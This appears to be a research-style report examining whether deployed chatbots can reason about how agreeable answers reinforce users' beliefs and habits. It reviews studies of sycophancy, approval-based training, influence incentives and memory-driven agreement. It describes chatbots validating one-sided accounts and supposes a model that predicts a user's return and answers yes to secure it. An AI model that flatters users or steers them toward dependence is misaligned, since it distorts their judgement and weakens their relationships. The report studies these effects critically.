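# Can a deployed AI system reason about how its answers reinforce patterns in its users?

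## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A chatbot is a program that holds a written conversation. Today's chatbots run on large language models, systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of whatever text they receive. People use them for computer code and homework, and also for help with family troubles. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of a ChatGPT update that it withdrew within days, noted that many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Such advice can change what a user believes, wants and does before she next writes to the same chatbot. This report asks whether the model can take that effect into account while it answers her.

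Imagine a woman who asks a chatbot every evening whether she was right in her latest quarrel with her sister. The chatbot hears only her account and always answers yes, which may well be correct some of the time.

### One answer, followed round the loop

The first link is that the answer leaves her surer than she was. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how this could happen even to someone who reasons carefully and has no bias of her own. An unbiased adviser would draw evidence *d* from the way things really are, which the paper writes as *p(d | true process)*. An agreeable chatbot draws its examples from the user's own hypothesis *h\**, which gives *p(d | h\*)*. If she treats each example as fresh evidence, she grows more confident every night without learning anything new about her sister. The paper also tests this mechanism in people.

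Next, she writes differently. Perhaps she stops mentioning that she shouted first, because the replies are warmer without it. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes users who learn which phrasings get useful responses and adopt the chatbot's conversational style, after which the chatbot adapts to the adapted user. Each answer therefore helps shape the text that later answers respond to. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) found some quantitative evidence of this mutual influence in *The Dynamics of Delusion*. They fitted statistical models to chat logs of people who showed delusional thinking, and a model with influence in both directions fit substantially better than one in which the human was the main influence. Those are extreme cases, though, and a woman with an ordinary family quarrel may change much less. A better fit to logs is also weaker evidence than an experiment.

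The third link goes through the developer. If the user presses the thumbs-up button, she produces a *user approval signal*, a rating or choice by users that a developer can use to train a model. The developer may use her ratings to train the next model, but doesn't have to. OpenAI did use such ratings in the update it withdrew, which included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

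Finally, the new model answers her and everybody else. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the same episode, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit them all. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) write in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that developers mostly optimise language models for all users collectively, whereas a recommender system (the software that picks the next video or post) adjusts to each user. The woman's approval, pooled with that of many others, can thus shift the answer a stranger gets about his brother. Qiu and colleagues also say that developers mistakenly treat such approval as independent of the model they are training, when her liking for a plain yes comes partly from the yeses she has already received.

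A *feedback loop* here is a cycle in which answers change the user and the changed user changes later answers. The first two steps can happen overnight, without any change to the model. The full loop takes as long as the developer takes to release a new version, which may not be long. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in about a year.

### What the model has to work with

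A *deployed model* is a trained model in public use. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusted and that determine how it turns input into output. They stay fixed while the model answers. A friend who took forty phone calls about the same sister would learn something from them, but forty conversations don't change a deployed model's weights.

The *context*, the text that the model reads before it answers, does vary from evening to evening. It contains the conversation so far and often the developer's standing instructions. Some products add a stored profile, with notes on the user or material from earlier chats. If the woman opens a new chat each night in a product without memory, the model receives her fortieth question without the previous thirty-nine, so it has no pattern to reason about. One long conversation, or a stored note that she often fights with her sister, would give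 it one.

Many models also write a *reasoning trace*, intermediate text that comes before the answer. A trace lets the model work through consequences step by step, for instance that agreeing with a user again might make an apology less likely. The answer may not follow from those steps, however.

The model usually has no information about what happened after the chat, such as whether the woman called her sister or whether they made up. It receives that information only if she mentions it later in text that reaches the context. The developer has more to go on. OpenAI describes trials with a small number of users in which it compares versions of a model by users' ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and their usage patterns. But these are aggregate figures for the people who decide whether to launch, and they don't normally reach the model during a conversation. So if a deployed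 model reasons about its influence on this woman, it must mostly infer that influence from what the context reveals about her and what its weights encode about people in general.

### How training from human feedback works

Developers first train a model on a large body of text, then on examples of good responses, and then with reinforcement learning. As OpenAI explains it, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update to the weights makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. When the ratings derive from human judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers typically use a sample of those judgements to fit a reward function, a scoring rule that imitates the raters, and then train the model to score well on it. Human approval is seldom the only signal. OpenAI also lists correctness,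 safety and agreement with its written rules for model behaviour, and the relative weighting of the signals affects the result. If raters tend to prefer "yes, you were right" to "how would your sister tell it?", and no other signal counteracts that preference, the model will give the first kind of answer more often, even if nobody at the company wants it to.

### Words for what changes in a person

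A *preference* is what a person would choose or approve of at a given time. The definition includes time because preferences change. The woman may want to make peace in January and want a verdict by March. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use a broader term, cognitive state, which includes beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how a person evaluates an outcome. A *disposition* is a tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way that lasts longer than any one choice. For example, the woman may be quick to assume the worst of her sister.

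*Reinforcement* of a person means that a response makes the behaviour before it more likely to recur. Reinforcement learning shares the term's origin in psychology but is otherwise unrelated, since it changes a model. In the example, the behaviour could be asking for a verdict, telling the story one-sidedly, or even quarrelling. Some researchers use the word in another sense. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), for example, applies it to a user who already shares the AI's stance and then holds it more strongly. Either kind of reinforcement can happen without the other, since she might grow surer of herself and ask less often, or come back nightly without growing any surer.

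*Engagement* is how much people use a product, as measured by figures such as clicks, time spent or return visits. A user's nightly visits count the same whether she comes because the advice is good or because she can't settle without it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, states that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to for the value and not out of compulsion.

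### When agreement becomes sycophancy

The meaning of *sycophancy* has changed. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects the main definitions, beginning with Ajeya Cotra's from 2021, which described people who will do whatever makes you happy in the short term, regardless of the long-term consequences. Later experimenters needed a definition they could score. Perez and colleagues looked for models that repeat back the user's preferred answer, and Sharma and colleagues looked for responses that match the user's beliefs instead of the truth. These later definitions omit long-term consequences, which matter to the question of how answers reinforce patterns in users, but which a test of single answers could hardly measure.

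Researchers still have no agreed definition of sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Of the experts, 94.3% considered sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but they differed substantially over which behaviours count. The choice of behaviours affects how models rank. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark of whether models give way to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which covers validation and framing in open-ended advice. Ye and colleagues treat sycophancy as a pattern in outputs and assume no intention behind it, which is sensible because intention is hard to observe.

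Agreement alone doesn't make an answer sycophantic, because users are often right. On questions of fact, sycophancy is fairly easy to identify. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic when the model echoes a false claim, and it examines only cases in which the model answers a neutral prompt correctly, to avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy. A family quarrel has no correct answer to check against, so the approach in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) is more useful there. It counts only inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses what the user asserts, wants or thinks of herself when it should have corrected her, added a caveat or resisted. It has separate labels for claims that are valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or based on values, and for private experiences that nobody else can verify.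 It also counts a strong challenge to a valid claim as an error.

The woman's message may contain several of these at once. She may say that her sister arrived two hours late, a factual claim the chatbot can agree with if it is true. She may say that she felt humiliated, which is hers to report. She may also say that her sister *meant* to humiliate her, but the chatbot has no way to support that claim, and a flat yes would be sycophantic. From here on, *sycophancy* means agreeing with or validating the user when the case calls for correction or qualification.

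Sycophancy is a property of a reply, while reinforcement is an effect on a person. Reinforcement can occur without sycophancy, as when an accurate yes strengthens a user's habit of seeking a verdict every night. A sycophantic yes can also have no effect on the user, especially if she has noticed that the answer is always yes.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

People who say that a chatbot "knows what it is doing" to its users may mean any of four things.

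| Claim | In the woman's case | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training selected answers that change users | Yes became common because it scored well, and yes changes her | Models before and after training, plus measurements on users |
| The model represents the effect | Some internal state carries the information that a yes will harden her view | Reading and altering the model's internal activity |
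| The model predicts the effect | For this woman and this answer, it can produce a forecast better than a guess | Forecasts set against what people later did |
| The prediction alters the answer | Without the forecast, the answer would have been different | Changing the forecast while the question stays the same |

The first claim can be true without the others. Suppose that, over many conversations, raters approve of a yes slightly more often than of a balanced reply. Training then makes the model more likely to say yes. The woman gets her yes and becomes more set in her view. This can happen even if nothing inside the model represents her future state of mind, because training selected for yes using only the raters' immediate approval.

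A toy experiment makes the same point more starkly. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a learner that consists of two adjustable numbers, its guesses for two random targets that average zero. The intended solution is to guess zero for both. The catch is that a guess above 0.5 for one target makes the other less variable at the next step, and so reduces later errors. Ordinary training left this trick alone. But when the researchers added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst-scoring learners with copies of the best, the learners often came to use it. Two numbers have no room for a representation of the future, let alone a plan. Selection was enough. (A language model has vastly more room, so the experiment shows that the first claim doesn't need the others, and it leaves open whether they are true of chatbots.)

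Even the first claim requires more than an incentive. A training objective has an *influence incentive* when the behaviour that scores best under it changes the user's preferences. Krueger and colleagues distinguish the presence of an incentive from a learner's pursuit of it, since a learner may lack the data or capacity to find the best-scoring behaviour. Much depends on the *optimisation horizon*, which is how far into the future training counts rewards. If training counts only tonight's rating, a yes scores best because it pleases her tonight, and her growing certainty is a by-product. If it counted her ratings over a whole year, making her easier to satisfy with a yes could itself earn reward.

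The second claim is harder to establish than it looks. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recover a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with accuracies of 0.91 to 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) recovered the same attributes with the same range of accuracies from the user's wording alone, without a language model. The probes may therefore have picked up little beyond word choice. The model may still have a picture of its user, but these accuracies can't establish that it does.

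Interventions offer better evidence. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a compact internal representation of the user that researchers can read and overwrite. When they changed what the model inferred about a user's intent but kept the request the same, how readily it refused changed too. An inference about the user can evidently affect the answer. But representing how the answer will affect the user is a further step beyond representing who she is or what she wants.

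In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) define intent in a way that comes close to the fourth claim. A system has intent, on their definition, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that researchers have no consensus on how to measure intent, and that a language model's picture of the world is implicit and hard to access. A reasoning trace in which the model remarks that the woman may be growing dependent would be some evidence of a prediction. But if the model still answers yes, the prediction may not have affected its answer.

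None of the four claims settles whether a model *should* weigh its influence. A model would satisfy the fourth claim if it predicted that she would harden and therefore asked how the sister would tell the story, but also if it predicted that she would return tomorrow and answered yes to make that happen.

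## What repeated agreement does to users

If the woman is more sure of herself after forty evenings with an agreeable chatbot, the chatbot may have caused the change, or she may have been growing less sympathetic to her sister anyway. We can't tell which from her chat logs. An experiment can separate the two explanations, because randomly assigning people to a more or less agreeable chatbot spreads stubborn, lonely and quarrelsome people evenly across the groups. Several teams ran such experiments in 2025 and 2026, and their results seem to conflict. In one, a single agreeable conversation left people more convinced that they were right. In another, a chatbot that mostly argued for the user's view moved people away from it. Much of the conflict comes from the teams' different choices of comparison.

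### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorse something the user has done or plans to do. They tested the models on 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The forum's community had ruled against the poster in every one of the posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful actions.

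The paper's best-known figure is that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do. The Decoder repeated it in nearly those words, as did Science Media Centre Spain's *AI chatbots reinforce users' misconceptions by agreeing with them too readily*. It sounds like a ratio. Human advisers endorsed the user in 39% of the advice requests, so a ratio would put the models at about 58%. But the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, and on the advice requests those differences average 48, which puts the models at about 87%. On the forum posts a ratio isn't even possible, because the human rate is zero by selection. The 49 is therefore almost certainly a gap in percentage points. (It may simply be the mean of 48, 51 and 47, but Cheng and colleagues don't show the calculation.)

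The 87% leaves out replies that take no explicit side, and a typical model took an explicit side in only 885 of its 3,027 replies. The forum figure comes from replies in which the models had to give only a verdict for or against the poster, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of the same title. Chatbots do not normally talk this way. According to the preprint, the tests ran between March and August 2025. They included GPT-5 and GPT-4o but no models released in the past year.

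### One conversation about a real quarrel

Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of such agreement in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, and registered their analyses in advance. In the experiment closest to the woman's case, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict, for instance over excluding someone or meddling in someone's business, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that took their side or one that didn't.

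Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change something about themselves. Those with the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points higher on being right than the other group did, a difference of about 25%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 0.81 to 1.26 points. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.49 points, or about 10%.

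The other two experiments, with 804 and 801 participants, used written scenarios. Participants imagined themselves as the offender in one of four forum disputes and read a single reply. The effects were larger, at 2.07 and 1.55 points on being right and 1.34 and 1.04 points on repair, perhaps because people are more easily swayed about a quarrel that isn't theirs. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Of those who read the disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read the agreeable one. Writing a message is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, although nobody received the messages.

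A warmer or more machine-like tone made no significant difference to how much agreement swayed people. Neither did telling participants that a human had written the reply, even though they trusted the supposed human more. Participants who thought the adviser was objective were swayed more. This is a problem because participants often described the agreeable chatbot as fair or honest when it had only echoed them.

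The 1.03-point difference in the live experiment is between people who used a chatbot that took their side and people who used one that condemned them, so it doesn't isolate the effect of agreement. According to the preprint, the agreeable chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", while the other had instructions to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The two groups ended up at roughly 5.2 and 4.2. If participants would have put themselves at 4.7 without any chat, each chatbot moved them half a point. If they would have put themselves at 5.2, the agreeable chatbot changed nothing and the condemning one caused the whole difference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as tacit approval.

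### Agreement against a neutral chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, added the missing condition, a neutral chatbot. It wrote an ordinary reply, and a second pass through the model then removed any validating or affirming language. The agreeable chatbot was instructed to support the user's views. Both ran on GPT-4o, with the same instructions on tone and format. The five preregistered studies had 3,075 participants in total.

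Some of the expected effects of a single chat did not appear when the agreeable chatbot was compared with a neutral one. In an additional study with 1,099 people, participants who used the agreeable chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. In the team's longer trial, participants with the agreeable chatbot felt more certain of their views than those with a chatbot that challenged them, but not significantly more certain than those with the neutral one. Certainty about one's views isn't quite the same as a rating of who was right in a quarrel, but the pattern suggests that a fair part of the difference Cheng and colleagues measured came from the disapproving chatbot.

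Agreement did change how supported people felt. Ibrahim and colleagues report effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In a first survey, 228 people wanted emotional support (*d* = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (*d* = 0.64) more from people close to them than from an AI. But when 391 other people discussed a personal situation with a chatbot, the agreeable version scored higher than the neutral one on both kinds of support (*d* = 0.54 and 0.73, respectively). The two versions did not differ significantly on practical information.

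Another 592 participants named someone they would normally consult, had one conversation with a chatbot, and then predicted how a talk with that person would go. After talking to the agreeable chatbot, they expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (*d* = 0.26). The woman, for example, might never ring the friend who knows both sisters. However, the experiment measured expectations and didn't track whether participants later talked to the person they had named.

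### Three weeks of agreement

The fourth of these studies is the longest test of agreement itself. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 US adults to an agreeable, a neutral or a challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks. They chose topics from a list of situations in which a person might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbot kept no memory between sessions.

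Each week participants rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their chatbot and to friends and family. They still favoured friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale in the agreeable group than in the neutral group (*d* = 0.19). This effect is small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person with the agreeable chatbot would lean further towards AI advice about 55% of the time, assuming that the answers follow a bell curve.

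Participants in the agreeable group were also less satisfied with their real-world social lives than those in the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70, *d* = 0.20), although they spent about as much time with other people (*d* = −0.03). Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that users compare how well the chatbot and other people understand them. The neutral group felt better understood by people than by its chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the agreeable group the gap was only 0.13. A statistical analysis linked the smaller gap to the lower satisfaction. This explanation is less secure than the finding that satisfaction differed, because the researchers randomised only the chatbot, not how understood participants felt.

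Several other measures hardly changed. Intellectual humility, the readiness to admit that one might be wrong, was nearly the same in the agreeable and neutral groups (*d* = 0.01). Participants with the agreeable chatbot did not feel less understood by other people, and did not rate themselves significantly further above the average person. Mood over the three weeks didn't differ between the groups either. Of the four preregistered primary outcomes, only the inclination to seek advice changed. Social satisfaction was preregistered as an exploratory measure, which is a reason to want a replication before relying on that result.

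*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* predicts that users become more confident with every agreeable answer. In the three-week trial, participants' certainty stayed flat or declined slightly, and the shift in advice-seeking appeared early and then held. Only their feeling that the chatbot understood them grew from session to session, and it grew somewhat in the neutral group as well. These results don't refute the prediction, because the trial never kept participants on a single quarrel, where one-sided examples could accumulate. But the best long trial so far offers little evidence that twelve agreeable conversations harden a person's opinions more than the first few do.

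### When agreement comes with information

Economists have tested whether an agreeable chatbot makes people decide differently than they would with no chatbot. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited 1,510 US adults and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of thirty. Most involved real money. In one, the dictator game, a participant chooses how much of three dollars to send to a stranger. Others covered investing, saving, estimating a tax bill, forecasting and contributing to a common pot.

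Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a substantial amount. For each decision, they were then randomly assigned to have no conversation, talk with an ordinary chatbot, or talk with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chats lasted about three minutes. Participants then made their final choice.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and 62% of the considerations it raised did so. If agreement feeds on itself, people who lean up should end higher and people who lean down should end lower. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with the equation

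*Choice = α + β₀ · LeanUp + β₁ · Chat · LeanUp + β₂ · Chat · LeanDown + ε*

in which *LeanUp* and *LeanDown* mark the initial leaning and *Chat* marks a conversation with the AI. The term *β₁* is the effect of the chat on people who leaned up, *β₂* is its effect on people who leaned down, and *β₁ − β₂* is the change in the distance between them. A positive result would mean that the chatbot drives them apart.

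The chat narrowed the gap between people who leaned up and people who leaned down by 0.216 standard deviations. Those who leaned up came down by 0.113, and those who leaned down went up by 0.103. Without a chat the gap was 1.028, so a three-minute conversation closed about a fifth of it. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions, and only one, on how much to pay for coffee, showed a marginally significant widening.

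Hardly anyone saw this coming. The researchers described the experiment to 249 experts, mainly from economics, psychology and computer science, and 82.3% of them predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push choices further apart. (For this comparison Conlon and Schwardmann measured three yes-or-no decisions differently, which reduces the effect from about 0.22 to 0.13. The experts still had the direction wrong.)

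The one-sided adviser most likely made people less one-sided because 38% of its considerations still pointed the other way, and those were the ones participants were most likely to have overlooked. A person who already wants to send the stranger money has probably thought of generosity, but may not have considered that the money could get lost on the way. The accuracy results support this explanation, since participants' errors on tasks with a correct answer were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after the ordinary chat than without one. People may instead have noticed the flattery and reacted against it, but then more flattery should have moved them further from their leaning.

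The more sycophantic chatbot moved participants less. It raised the share of supporting considerations to 77%, and the narrowing fell to 0.033, too small to distinguish from no effect. So sycophancy cancelled the benefit of the advice, though it didn't leave participants more extreme than they would have been alone.

### Weeks of use, assigned and chosen

Other trials followed people for weeks without varying how much the chatbot agreed. They provide evidence on whether chatbot use itself changes a person, and they show that inferring its effects from heavy users can be misleading.

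*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 participants. The researchers assigned each person to chat by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use.

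Participants who used the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in. This finding is a correlation, because the study randomly assigned people to voice or text but let them choose how long to use it. Heavy use may make people lonelier, but lonely people may also talk to a chatbot more, and a bad month could cause both. Fang and colleagues also had no group without a chatbot, so their null result shows only that these versions didn't differ detectably from each other, not that chatbots are harmless.

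Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did include such a group. They had 183 people spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships. But with so few participants, the trial could easily have missed effects as small as those Ibrahim and colleagues reported.

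In the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a larger impact on their relationships. This is also a correlation, and the measure didn't distinguish good effects from bad ones, so someone who thought Replika had helped her marriage could get the same score as someone who thought it had harmed hers.

Longer studies have had mixed results. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a twelve-month survey of 2,149 adults, who chose how much to use chatbots. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, reports on severely lonely students in China whose loneliness eased after one, three and five months with Replika. Unlike the students, most of the surveyed adults weren't very lonely at the start, which may explain some of the difference. Neither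 study separates the effect of agreement from the effects of everything else a chatbot does.

### Whether people come back for it

Feeling surer is not yet reinforcement. For that, the woman would have to come back for another verdict.

Cheng and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to use the same chatbot again for similar questions. After the live chat, these ratings were 13% higher for the agreeable chatbot than for the disapproving one. Participants also rated the agreeable chatbot's replies 9% higher for quality and trusted its competence and integrity more. These differences are modest, considering that the disapproving chatbot had told participants their conduct was morally unacceptable.

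Ibrahim and colleagues offered a fairer choice in their last study. Five hundred people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, unlabelled and in random order, and then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The agreeable chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected if people had no preference. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

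Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on economic decisions points the other way. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less inclined to choose it again. Their choice had a small chance of determining which chatbot they got later, so they had a reason to choose honestly. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that ordinary chatbots may already be about as validating as people like. That is compatible with the 54.6%, since that experiment compared some agreement with none, while this one compared a lot with even more. The purpose of the chat probably matters too. A person estimating a tax bill for a bonus wants the right number, whereas someone who has just described a painful evening may mainly want company. Developers who train on user approval therefore have reason to care which kind of user is giving it.

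### How the results fit together

| Study | People | Comparison | Exposure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | 800 | Chatbot that disapproves | One chat, eight rounds | Being right +1.03 points of 7; repair −0.49 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, long trial | 1,364 | Neutral chatbot | Twelve chats, three weeks | Shift towards AI advice, *d* = 0.19; humility unchanged |
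| Conlon and Schwardmann | 1,510 | No chat | Chats of about three minutes, one session | Distance between leanings −0.216 standard deviations |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Other versions of the chatbot | Four weeks | No significant effect of assignment |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | Word games | Ten minutes a day, 21 days | No significant overall effect |

The differences in the comparison column explain most of the apparent disagreement between these studies. If Conlon and Schwardmann had left out the no-chat group, they would have compared only an ordinary chatbot with a more agreeable one and found that extra agreement leaves people about 0.18 standard deviations further apart. They might well have concluded that sycophancy polarises, which would have fitted the result from Cheng and colleagues. With the no-chat group included, the same data show that an ordinary chatbot helps and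 a very agreeable one doesn't. Both descriptions are correct. The comparison between chatbots is the one a developer needs when deciding how agreeable to make a model, but someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot at all needs to know how using one compares with not using one.

Politics shows a similar pattern, at least in Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of an experiment by Rathje and colleagues. Standard models did not change attitudes to four divisive issues, while models explicitly instructed to agree or disagree sometimes did. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that one sycophantic conversation makes political views more extreme, but they omit the finding about standard models, which are the ones most people use.

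The type of decision probably matters too, though there is less evidence for this. In the economic tasks, the chatbot had all the details of the problem and could point out something the participant had missed. In the woman's case, it has only her account of the quarrel and can't report what her sister saw. She also has more to lose by changing her mind than someone who formed a view about coffee a minute ago. These are reasons to expect less correction in personal matters, but none of the experiments tests them directly. To do so, researchers would have to compare people's judgements of their own quarrels after an agreeable chat with their judgements after no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral decisions, so any reduction in correction can't just be due to people being touchy about morality.

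The economic experiment also measured how confident participants were that the right choice lay on their side, and the ordinary chatbot didn't drive that confidence apart either. This result counts against the idea that agreement hardens attitudes but leaves choices alone. The number of conversations doesn't explain much of the difference so far. The narrowing showed no trend over a session of ten decisions, and the shift towards AI advice appeared early and then held roughly steady over three weeks.

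Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects can add up when hundreds of millions of people use these systems. That is a fair point about harm, but small benefits would add up too, such as those from a chatbot that makes people slightly more accurate. A small average effect can also hide large changes in a few people. The team looked for larger effects among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high prior trust in AI, and did not find the effects concentrated in those groups. Still, an experiment with 1,364 ordinary volunteers would have trouble detecting an effect that occurs in one user in ten thousand.

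### A state after the chat, or a lasting disposition

Most of these experiments measured participants' state right after a conversation. Cheng and colleagues asked their questions as soon as the conversation ended, and Conlon and Schwardmann recorded each decision within minutes of the chat. The single-conversation studies by Ibrahim and colleagues also took their measurements right away. A person who feels completely in the right in the evening may feel embarrassed by the next morning, and none of these studies followed up with participants the next day.

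The three-week trial comes closer to measuring a disposition, because participants reported their general tendencies before and after. The results on those tendencies are mixed. Intellectual humility, perhaps the most trait-like thing anyone measured, didn't change. The inclination to take problems to a chatbot could be a new habit, but participants had a fresh conversation every other day, so the weekly surveys may have measured a short-lived warmth that each session renewed. Researchers could tell the two apart by taking the chatbot away for a month and then repeating the survey.

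Long trials also have limits. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that volunteers who chat on a schedule, and know that researchers are logging every word, may behave differently from people who open an app because they are upset. If researchers tell participants to hold twelve conversations, they also can't use that number to test whether agreement makes people come back, which is reinforcement in the strict sense. Guingrich and Graziano did monitor whether participants continued voluntarily for four weeks after the trial, but they were comparing Replika with word games, and the two differ in much more than how often they agree with the user.

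## How conversation history and stored profiles return a user's views to them

In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the chatbot began every session with an empty context. Commercial chatbots often have earlier material to draw on, because a single conversation can run to hundreds of messages and many products carry notes on the user from one chat to the next. The woman who quarrels with her sister may therefore get different answers in March than she got in January, even if the model hasn't changed.

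### One turn of the loop

If a user writes that her sister humiliated her again at dinner and asks whether she was wrong to leave, the model produces a continuation that fits her message. A reply that accepts the word "humiliated" fits more easily than a question about what the sister said. Myra Cheng, the lead author of the study of 11 models, says in Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking* that a model can't identify which parts of a prompt are wrong, so it has to take the user's framing at face value. This slightly overstates the constraint, since a model can respond with a question or hedge, but it can't check the user's account with her sister.

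If the reply says that leaving was a healthy response to humiliation, the claim that her sister humiliated her now appears in the context twice, once in the model's own words. Her next message can then ask whether she should skip her sister's birthday, since her sister does this on purpose. The next reply may accept this added motive too, even though neither she nor the model has produced any new evidence about the sister.

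Models tend to continue as they began, so their earlier replies affect their later ones. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) notes that Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation, and compares changing its course midway to steering a ship that is already moving.

A stored profile extends the loop beyond one conversation, because software extracts notes from old chats and retrieves them for new ones. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) distinguishes ordinary sycophancy, in which the model agrees with something in the current prompt, from sycophancy caused by memory, in which the model may defer to a belief that the user stated weeks ago and hasn't mentioned today. *PersistBench* (2026) counts this as a failure when the question calls for a neutral answer and the stored belief or trait inappropriately shapes the reply. For example, the woman might ask how to seat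 twelve people at a party and get a plan that keeps her sister at the far end.

### What real histories do to advice

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges sent their everyday questions to the study's chatbot, which ran on GPT 4.1 Mini. Each student sent an average of 90 queries, all in one continuous conversation. The researchers then gave these histories to several models and asked for new answers.

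For the first test, on personal advice, the researchers took ten posts from the Reddit forum on bad behaviour in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They rewrote the posts so that any student could plausibly have sent them, and ended each with some version of "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Every model answered with no context, with a student's full history, and with a short profile that a model had written from that history.

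| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full history | Change with stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

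The paper reports these changes as percentages, but they are percentage points because they come from a regression on a yes-or-no outcome. Gemini sided with the user in under a third of cases without a profile and in about three quarters with one. All five are older models, and the GPT 5.1 result shows that the rise isn't inevitable.

Two results count against the explanation that the models had learned what each student wanted to hear. First, a filler context of the same length, made of unrelated factual and writing conversations with no personal details, raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama, not far from the effect of the students' own histories. Second, in the two models the researchers checked, how accurately the model had understood a student's personality made no significant difference. The profile also came with an instruction to personalise the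 answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than anything in the notes.

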